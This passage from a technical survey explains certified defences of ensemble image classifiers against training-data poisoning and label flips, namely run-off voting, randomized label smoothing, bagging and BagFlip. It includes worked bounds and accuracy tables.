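where m is now the number of referendums. Two models that vote the same way on all m inputs are interchangeable, so the attacker only has to decide how many models to control from each of at most 2^m groups. For three inputs there are eight groups. For a test set of thousands, the bound is far too large to be useful.

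An attacker who wants to change every prediction on a list can again use a greedy algorithm. The algorithm of Erdélyi and colleagues counts how many votes each referendum still needs and repeatedly chooses the voter who supplies the most missing votes per unit of price. If the initial shortfalls add up to D₀, the total price is at most 1 + ln D₀ times the minimum. They also construct prices for which the algorithm comes close to this bound. In the example with three models and three inputs, the algorithm chooses two models to control, the minimum possible.

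With 50 models and 10,000 inputs, the guaranteed factor can be as high as 13.5, which is a weak guarantee because controlling 26 models is always enough to change every prediction. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the goal is to change as many predictions as possible with a fixed number of flips, which is the goal Chen and colleagues study. A greedy attacker could then spend every flip narrowing leads without overturning any. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (2009) describes a related problem, in which a lobby values some referendums more than others and a simple greedy algorithm may win the wrong ones.

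## Two-round voting

When each model casts one vote, a model that votes for neither of the two leading classes does little to protect the winner. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of these models by adding a second round. This changes only how the ensemble counts votes, so the base models need no extra training.

A neural network gives every class a score and votes for the class with the highest score. The two classes with the most votes in the first round advance to the second, where every base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Ties in both rounds go to the class with the lower index. With only two classes, the rule gives the same result as a single vote.

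Rezaei and colleagues apply the rule to ensembles with separate training subsets and to Finite Aggregation. With separate subsets, one flip still affects only one model, but under the black-box assumption the attacker can now rearrange all of that model's scores and so control its vote in both rounds.

Suppose seven models rank three classes as follows:

| Number of models | Highest score | Second | Lowest score |
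|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |

In a single vote, A wins with three votes, while B and C get two each. Moving one vote from A to B makes B the winner, so the minimal attack size is 1. Under the two-round rule, the same change leaves A with two votes, B with three and C with two. A wins the tie with C and advances to the second round, where it beats B by four votes to three because both models that voted for C rank A above B.

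### Winning the final, or keeping the winner out of it

Let a be the class that wins before the attack. Let n_k be the number of first-round votes for class k, and m_kc the number of models that score k above c. Primes mark values after the attack. As before, s_kc is 1 if k has a lower index than c.

A rival c can reach the final and beat a there. This requires the smallest number of flips for which

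$$n'_c\ \ge\ n'_k+s_{kc}\ \text{ for every } k\neq a,c,\qquad m'_{ca}\ \ge\ m'_{ac}+s_{ac}$$

Alternatively, two rivals c and d can both overtake a in the first round and keep it out of the final:

$$n'_c\ \ge\ n'_a+s_{ac},\qquad n'_d\ \ge\ n'_a+s_{ad}$$

The minimal attack size is the smallest number of flips that achieves either outcome, over all rivals c and all pairs of rivals c and d.

Rezaei and colleagues bound the two outcomes separately. For the final, let b be the class that currently reaches it alongside a. A new finalist c has to overtake b in the first round and a in the second. One flip closes either gap by at most two votes, so the attacker needs at least

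$$\max\left\{\left\lceil\frac{n_b-n_c+s_{bc}}{2}\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil\frac{m_{ac}-m_{ca}+s_{ac}}{2}\right\rceil\right\}$$

flips, where a negative gap counts as zero. If c is b itself, only the second term applies, because b is already in the final.

In the example, A beats B in the final by five votes to two. B must close a gap of 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 to win, which takes two flips. C could overtake B in the first round with one flip, but it also trails A five to two in a direct comparison, so it too needs two flips.

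### A table over two gaps

Keeping a out of the final means closing two gaps together. Let g be the gap between a and c in the first round, and h the gap between a and d. Moving a vote from a to c closes g by two. It also closes h by one, because a has one vote fewer against both rivals. Moving the vote to d does the reverse. No other change to a single model does better, so the fewest flips F(g,h) satisfy

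$$F(g,h)=1+\min\{F(g-2,\,h-1),\ F(g-1,\,h-2)\}$$

when both gaps are at least 2. If one gap is 0 or 1, the attacker can move every vote to the rival with the larger gap. This takes half the larger gap, rounded up, and the first move also closes a gap of 1 to the other rival. Starting from these values, the dynamic programme fills in the rest of the table:

| g | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
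|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With gaps of 4 and 4, closing each one separately would take 2 + 2 = 4 flips. The table gives 3 because each vote that a loses narrows both gaps.

In the seven-model example, A is one vote ahead of both rivals and wins ties, so both gaps are 2. For these gaps, the table gives two flips. Moving one of A's votes to B and another to C leaves A with one vote and each rival with three. Beating A in the final also takes at least two flips, so the minimal attack size is 2, compared with 1 in single-round voting.

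A short formula can replace the table. If the attacker moves x votes to c and y to d, using k = x + y flips, then the gaps close by k + x and k + y. Together they close by 3k, which gives

$$F(g,h)=\max\left\{\left\lceil\frac g2\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil\frac h2\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil\frac{g+h}{3}\right\rceil\right\}$$

Rezaei and colleagues use the same three kinds of bound for Finite Aggregation, but they add up the largest possible effects, as its one-round certificate does, instead of dividing by 2 or 3.

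### When a second round makes the attack easier

The second round can also reduce the number of flips an attacker needs. Suppose eleven models rank the classes like this:

| Number of models | Highest score | Second | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In a single vote, A leads by two votes and the attacker needs two flips. Under the two-round rule, B wins its tie with C and reaches the final, where A beats B by eight votes to three.

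However, one flip is enough to change the prediction. Moving a vote from B to C puts C in the final instead of B. C then beats A by six votes to five, because the remaining B models prefer C to A. The attacker succeeds by weakening the runner-up, which Rezaei and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A defender who checked only the margin in the final would miss this attack.

The two-round rule doesn't raise the overall ceiling of about N/2 flips either, because a finalist can trail by at most N votes.

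### Why pairs of rivals matter, and the running time

For a single vote, we only had to check whether one rival could overtake the winner. Under the two-round rule, a winner overtaken by only one rival in the first round still reaches the final in second place. Two rivals must overtake it to keep it out, and there are (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 possible pairs of rivals, or 36 with ten classes.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, analyse how much computation this step takes. The table has on the order of N² entries, or about a million for 1,000 models. The defender fills it only once because it doesn't depend on the test input. Looking up all pairs then takes time proportional to K² for each prediction.

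The short formula makes both the table and most of the pairs unnecessary. F never decreases when a gap grows, so the two rivals with the smallest gaps give the minimum. The defender still has to compare a's score with every rival's score in every model, which takes time proportional to N × K, or about 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 models and ten classes. Running the models on the test input usually takes much longer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that the computation this requires grows linearly with the number of models if their size stays the same. The second round requires no more model runs, because it reuses the scores from the first.

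### Is the bound exact?

Rezaei and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the minimal attack size. Under the black-box assumption, F gives the exact number of flips needed to keep the winner out of the final, except in the trivial case of a single model. The bound for winning the final is not always exact, because it is calculated as if the same flips could close both gaps as fast as possible.

In an example with seven models, A, B and C receive 4, 2 and 1 votes. Both models that vote for B prefer C to A, and the model that votes for C prefers A to B. C trails B by one vote in the first round and trails A by four to three in a direct comparison. C loses ties in both cases, so each gap is 2. One flip can close either gap, so the bound is 1.

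No single flip lets C overtake both B in the first round and A in the final. To overtake B with one flip, C must take a vote from one of B's models, but those models already prefer C to A, so the flip doesn't help C in the final. To overtake A there, C needs one of A's models. The true minimum is 2 flips, which is enough for B to win the final. The certificate is therefore 0, although the true radius is 1. The one-round formula certifies one flip on the same first-round votes, so the two-round certificate can be weaker than the one-round certificate even when the true radii are equal.

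The bound also accounts only for c overtaking b. If a fourth class has nearly as many votes as b, c may have to overtake that class too.

Hammoudeh and Lowd change the starting values of the dynamic programme and say that this makes their guarantee tight against a worst-case attacker. Their version matches the original once we account for the different definitions of the gap, because both solve that step exactly. They keep the same bound for winning the final, so the example above also applies to their certificate.

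The defender can compute the exact minimum with a little more counting. For each rival c, try r = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Assume that the attacker makes r models rank c first, which gives c a total of n_c + r votes in the first round.
2. Work out how many votes every other class except a must lose for c to finish ahead of it. If these add up to more than r, then r flips are not enough.
3. Take these votes from models that prefer a to c wherever possible, and spend the remaining flips on other models that prefer a to c.
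4. Check whether c now beats a in the final.

The exact minimal attack size is the smallest successful r over all rivals or the smallest F, whichever is lower. Each combination of c and r takes about K steps, so the search takes time proportional to at most K² × N, plus the time to compare scores.

*Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the exact minimum number of votes that must change to alter the result of a plurality election with a run-off. The paper treats ties differently, counting a candidate as a winner if some way of breaking the ties makes that candidate win.

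Rezaei and colleagues suggest trying elections with more than two rounds. In one natural version, the class with the fewest votes drops out in each round. Xia shows that deciding whether changing a single vote can alter the outcome of such an election is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited. A certificate for an ensemble that votes this way might still be practical with ten classes.

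### Gains in certified accuracy

Rezaei and colleagues compared one-round and two-round voting on the same base models. The table shows 2023 results for separate subsets. The attack size again counts inserted and deleted images.

| Dataset | Models | Attack size | Certified accuracy, one round | Certified accuracy, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.38% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 32.42% | 37.15% |
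| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 49.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10 | 44.31% | 46.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 40 | 18.99% | 23.16% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 49.12% | 51.34% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 5 | 46.16% | 46.09% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 20 | 22.84% | 26.86% |

The gains are largest for large attacks. For small ones, the second round can slightly reduce certified accuracy, because it relies on model scores that may carry little information about either finalist. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gains. In 16 runs with 50 models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an attack size of 10 averaged 46.45% with one round and 49.14% with two, with standard deviations of about 0.2 percentage points.

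For Finite Aggregation, the largest gains from a second round were 4.79 percentage points on MNIST (19,200 models, attack size 500), 4.73 on CIFAR-10 (4,000 models, attack size 50) and 3.54 on GTSRB (3,200 models, attack size 25). A second round can also replace much of the extra training. On CIFAR-10 with an attack size of 40, 250 separately trained models reached 23.16% with two rounds, while 4,000 Finite Aggregation models reached 21.99% with one. Training took about 3 hours for the 250 models and 47.3 hours for the 4,000.

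In their abstract, Rezaei and colleagues also claim improvements of 12% to 27% over the previous best method. Most of that comes from training up to 32 networks on each subset with different random seeds and averaging their scores. On CIFAR-10 with 50 subsets and an attack size of 20, this raised certified accuracy to 46.95% with one round of voting, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation. The second round added 0.66 points.

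Even the effect of averaging needs confirmation. Going from 16 to 32 networks per subset raised the one-round figure from 25.97% to 46.95% on CIFAR-10, but by less than one percentage point on GTSRB.

When the subsets are separate, these certificates also hold for the same number of label flips. Rezaei and colleagues didn't test the rule on SS-DPA. The second round would probably help less there, because SS-DPA's base models are more accurate and fewer votes go to classes outside the top two.

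### Later uses, and unequal flip costs

Hammoudeh and Lowd use two-round voting in ensembles whose models each see different features of every training example, such as different pixels. Their certificates give the number of features an attacker can change, across both training and test data, without changing the prediction. Adding the second round raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. These figures don't apply to label flips, because every model here trains on all the labels.

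*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) applies similar reasoning to elections whose counts include random noise to protect voters' privacy. If the noise changes the winner of a run-off, the true result must have been close. For example, if the noise changes the winner when each first-round count is off by at most 3 votes and the margin in the final is off by less than 4, changing at most 8 votes would have altered the true result.

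A white-box certificate for two-round voting doesn't appear to exist yet. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate the required number of flips only for a single vote, but their approach can be extended. The knapsack table would have to track two gaps at once to find the fewest flips that keep the winner out of the final. This takes about N³ steps for each pair of rivals, or K² × N³ in total. The defender would have to check every pair, because a rival with few votes may need far fewer flips to gain each additional vote.

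For the final, the defender needs to know how many flips make each model score c above a, even if its first-round vote goes to neither. For kernel models with fixed weights, the greedy algorithm that compares two classes gives exactly this number. Adding up the smallest of these numbers gives a lower bound on the flips c needs to beat a. The knapsack method gives a lower bound on the flips c needs to overtake b in the first round. The larger of the two is a valid lower bound for c, though it may again be too low because the same flips may not achieve both.

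## Ensembles built by random sampling or random relabelling

The ensembles above have a fixed list of base models. A defender can instead define the vote over every model that a random process could produce. With two classes and n training labels, there are 2^n ways to relabel the data, far too many to train a model on each. The defender therefore considers the probability that a randomly produced model votes for a class, and asks how much r label flips can change it.

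### Random relabelling

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) change each training label at random with probability q before training. The ensemble predicts the class that this procedure produces most often. Researchers had previously used randomized smoothing to protect classifiers against altered test inputs, by adding noise to those inputs.

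A given list of labels always produces the same model, so an attacker cannot change how any model votes. Flipping a label only changes how likely each model is to be produced. Suppose there are two classes, class A gets 95% of the vote, and random relabelling flips each label with probability q = 0.1. If the attacker flips one label, the share of relabellings in which it has its original value falls from 90% to 10%.

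In the worst case, A wins every time the original value appears. That accounts for 90 of its 95 percentage points, so A also wins half the time when the other value appears. After the flip, its share is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$$

and A still wins. If its share had been 94%, the same calculation would give 46%, and one flip might have been enough.

For r flips, the defender groups the relabellings by how many of the r flipped labels have their new value. In the worst case, A's votes come from the groups that lose the most weight. Assuming this case gives the best possible bound for an unknown learning method, but preparing the bound can take a lot of computation.

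### A formula for the number of flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a simpler bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Flipping one label changes the distribution of its random value by

$$(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}+q\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The labels change independently, so r flips produce r times this divergence.

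To change the prediction, the attacker must bring A's share down from p to one half. Sorting the relabellings into votes for and against A cannot increase the divergence, so the attack needs a divergence of at least

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p}=-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

The prediction is therefore safe from r flips if

$$r\ \le\ \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

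With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, this is 3.229 divided by 0.162, or 19.9, so the certificate is 19 flips. The number of training labels doesn't appear in the formula.

With more noise, each flip makes less difference, but the models are also trained on worse labels, which usually lowers p. With q = 0.1, certifying the same 19 flips would require p to be within about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of 1.

The formula is not tight. In the earlier example with a 95% share and q = 0.1, it certifies no flips, while the direct calculation certifies one. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at q = 0.4 the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

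### Linear models without sampling

A defender could estimate p by training many models on randomly relabelled data, but even a million models could not distinguish 0.99999999 from 1 − 10⁻³⁰. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least-squares regression on fixed features. As in kernel regression, the score is then a weighted sum of the training labels. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the model predicts class 1 if

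$$s=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

Random relabelling makes s a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound limits the probability that such a sum falls far below its mean. For any t > 0,

$$P\big(s\le\tfrac12\big)\ \le\ e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i y_i}\big]$$

where the y_i are now the random labels. The logarithm of the right-hand side is convex in t, so Newton's method quickly finds the value of t that gives the smallest bound. Subtracting this bound from 1 gives a guaranteed lower limit on p. The result involves no sampling error, and each test input takes time proportional to the number of training labels.

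For example, suppose 100 training labels are all 1, each has weight 1/100, and q is 0.1. The smallest bound is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and the formula then certifies 14 flips. The smoothed vote actually withstands up to 50 flips, because 50 flips leave equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and a score of exactly ½ counts as class 1. The certificate is much lower because it has to hold for every learning method with the same vote share.

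For two classes, a defender can compute the exact number of label flips needed to change the deployed classifier's prediction, without a probability bound. The classifier outputs class 1 if the best t is zero or positive, which happens exactly when the mean of s is at least ½. That mean is a weighted sum of the original labels, and flipping label i changes it by (1 − 2q)|α_i|, so the greedy algorithm for single kernel models finds the required number of flips.

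Both methods require weights that don't depend on the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues set the regularisation strength in their experiments partly from how well a linear model fits the training labels, so an attacker who changes labels could influence it.

### More than two classes

With K classes, the procedure changes a label with probability q and picks each of the other K − 1 classes equally often. The formula becomes

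$$r\ \le\ \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2\Big(1-\frac{Kq}{K-1}\Big)\ln\frac{(1-q)(K-1)}{q}}$$

With more classes, each particular wrong label is rarer in the random data, so one adversarial flip makes more difference. At q = 0.1, the divergence per flip is 1.76 with two classes and 3.91 with ten, so the same p certifies fewer than half as many flips with ten classes.

For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues apply the Chernoff bound to each pair of classes and use the predicted class's weakest comparison. This shows only that the class still beats each rival in more than half of the relabellings, so it may not have the most votes.

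### Certified accuracy with random labels

These are some of their 2020 results. Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training labels | Noise q | Certified accuracy, 1 flip | Certified accuracy, 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 93.99% | 89.18% |
| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 13,007 | 0.45 | 78.55% | 75.40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.50% | 51.67% |
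| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.01 | 88.00% | 42.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.80% | 62.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 70.40% | 53.84% |

Heavy noise helped only on the easy digit task, and only against large attacks. With 1,000 flips, certified accuracy on that task was 65.56% for q = 0.45 and 57.26% for q = 0.3. On the harder datasets, the smaller noise level was better at both attack sizes. The paper's text gives q = 0.12 for the CIFAR-10 median of 175 flips mentioned earlier, but its tables suggest that q was 0.012.

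Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended network on Dogfish and made it misclassify more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per image. The smoothed classifier provably classified 81.3% of test images correctly under attacks of that size.

They also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels with the largest effect on the score. On the digit task, accuracy under this attack was less than ten percentage points above the certified accuracy. Even when the accuracies are this close, the gap in flips can be large for individual images, as in the example with 14 and 50.

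### Random subsamples

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train each model on k examples drawn at random with replacement from the n training examples, and keep the labels unchanged. The ideal ensemble takes a vote over models trained on all n^k possible draws and predicts the class with the highest probability.

If an attacker flips r labels, one draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a whole subsample misses them with probability

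$$\Big(1-\frac rn\Big)^k$$

Subsamples without a flipped label produce the same votes as before. The attacker can at most control the rest, taking their votes from the winner and giving them to one rival. If the winner's share is p_a and the strongest rival's is p_b, the prediction is safe as long as

$$p_a-p_b\ >\ 2\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac rn\Big)^k\Big]$$

This condition is the half-the-gap rule with probabilities in place of vote counts. For n = 60,000, k = 100 and vote shares of 90% and 5%, the largest r that satisfies it is 331.

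In the ideal vote, every example appears in the same share of subsamples, so only the number of flipped labels matters. This avoids the covering problem that makes a fixed list of subsamples hard to certify.

The ideal vote can also withstand more flips than a vote over separate subsets of the same size. With 600 separate subsets of 100 examples, the certificate cannot exceed 300 flips, because the attacker can put each flip in a different subset. A unanimous ideal vote over random subsamples of 100 examples withstands 414 flips. Some subsamples contain several flipped labels while others contain none, so the attacker needs more flips to affect half of them.

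### Finding the certified size

For label flips, one can solve the condition for r directly. If the attacker can also insert and delete examples, the size of the dataset may change from n to n′, and Jia and colleagues require

$$\Big(\frac{n'}{n}\Big)^k-2\Big(\frac{\max(n,n')-r}{n}\Big)^k+1\ <\ p_a-p_b$$

for every n′ from n − r to n + r. They find the largest r by binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each step and takes about 16 steps for 60,000 examples. Checking every n′ at each step would be slow, but they show that the left-hand side is largest at one of at most two values, which they calculate directly.

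They also prove that this certificate is tight, so no larger one is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn. The proof constructs a worst-case learner that votes for the winner when its subsample contains the clean version of an example the attacker will alter, and for the rival when it contains the altered version. Flipping labels is enough, because the learner can distinguish the relabelled examples from the originals.

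The proof assumes that the two probability bounds add up to at most 1, that the remaining votes can be divided among the other classes without any overtaking the rival, and that both bounds are multiples of 1/n^k. As with the black-box certificate for separate subsets, a real ensemble may withstand many more flips, because real learning methods rarely respond to single examples in this way.

### A thousand models instead of all of them

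Nobody can train all n^k models, so Jia and colleagues train N of them on random subsamples and count their votes. The counts only estimate p_a and p_b, so they use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate confidence limits for a proportion, to get a lower bound on p_a and an upper bound on p_b from the counts.

The main experiments use N = 1,000 models and allow at most a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the whole test set is wrong. Dividing this allowance equally among the 10,000 test images and ten classes leaves an error probability of 10⁻⁸ for each estimate. If all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on p_a is the 1,000th root of 10⁻⁸, which is 98.17%.

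The table shows what a unanimous vote certifies with n = 60,000 and k = 100:

| Models trained | Lower bound on the winner's probability | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.18% | 241 |
| 1,000 | 98.17% | 393 |
| 10,000 | 99.82% | 412 |
| Ideal vote | 100% | 414 |

Additional models therefore only make the estimates more precise. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 models takes ten times as much training and adds 19 flips. With separate subsets, more models raise the ceiling on the certificate but leave each model with less data. With random subsamples, the defender chooses the number of models and their training set size independently, and the ceiling depends on n/k.

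Sampling error matters more when the vote is close. If the winner gets 550 of 1,000 votes and one rival gets the other 450, the confidence limits overlap and the procedure abstains.

The confidence level also assumes that the subsamples are independent of the attack. An attacker who knew them in advance could target the examples that appear in the most subsamples. The defender should therefore draw the subsamples after collecting the data, or at least keep the random seed secret.

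On MNIST, with 1,000 models and k = 100, certified accuracy was 91.1% when an attacker could alter, insert or delete 100 examples. Larger subsamples improved accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the attack grew, because each was more likely to contain an altered example.

Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with random relabelling on the digits 1 and 7. With 1,000 models and k = 50, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 altered examples, and the smoothing method had 0%. This result is weak evidence about label flips, because they had extended the smoothing method to cover altered images. The extension randomised all 784 pixels as well as the label, and they then divided the certified number of changes by 785. For label flips alone, the linear version above certified 89.18% of the same test set against 100 flips.

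### Combining both kinds of randomness

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) draws a random subsample and then randomly changes the labels, the features or both. Only the labels need noise to defend against label flips. A flipped label in the subsample may then do no harm, because the noise can give it the same value that the original label would have had after noise.

With two classes and noise q, we can match the random draws before and after the attack so that a flipped example shows the same label with probability 2q. Replacing r/n in the bagging condition with (1 − 2q)r/n then gives a simple certificate. In the example with vote shares of 90% and 5%, noise of 0.1 would raise the certificate from 331 to 413 flips if the shares stayed the same. Noisy labels usually shrink the lead, which cancels some or all of this gain.

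Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a tight bound. They group the possible outcomes by how many altered examples the subsample contains and how much closer the noisy data are to the original than to the altered version. They report that their method, BagFlip, outperforms that of Rosenfeld and colleagues against attacks on the training data.

Their main comparison with bagging concerns altered pixels. It used MNIST, 1,000 models and k = 100, and the noise changed each pixel with probability 0.2:

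| Attack | Share of training images altered | Certified accuracy, bagging | Certified accuracy, BagFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.54% | 90.72% |
| One pixel per image | 0.5% | 66.84% | 73.94% |
| One pixel per image | 1% | 0% | 46.20% |
| Any number of pixels | 0.53% | 61.46% | 39.21% |

Bagging's certified accuracy fell to zero beyond 0.66% of the training set, consistent with the 393 examples that a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can certify. The noise helped against one-pixel changes because it could easily hide them, but it was harmful when the attacker could replace the whole image.

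Training 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, with or without noise. The defender also prepares a table that lists the certificate for every possible vote count. Preparing the table took 16 seconds for bagging and 85 hours for BagFlip. An approximation with a small, known error reduced BagFlip's time to 2 hours.

Zhang and colleagues note that all such sampling methods also require the defender to train new models after a fixed number of predictions. The error allowance covers only the planned number of test inputs, while a deterministic ensemble can certify any number of inputs with the same models. However, planning for more inputs only slightly reduces the number of flips certified. If the defender in the table above allowed for a million test images instead of 10,000, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would certify 387 flips instead of 393.
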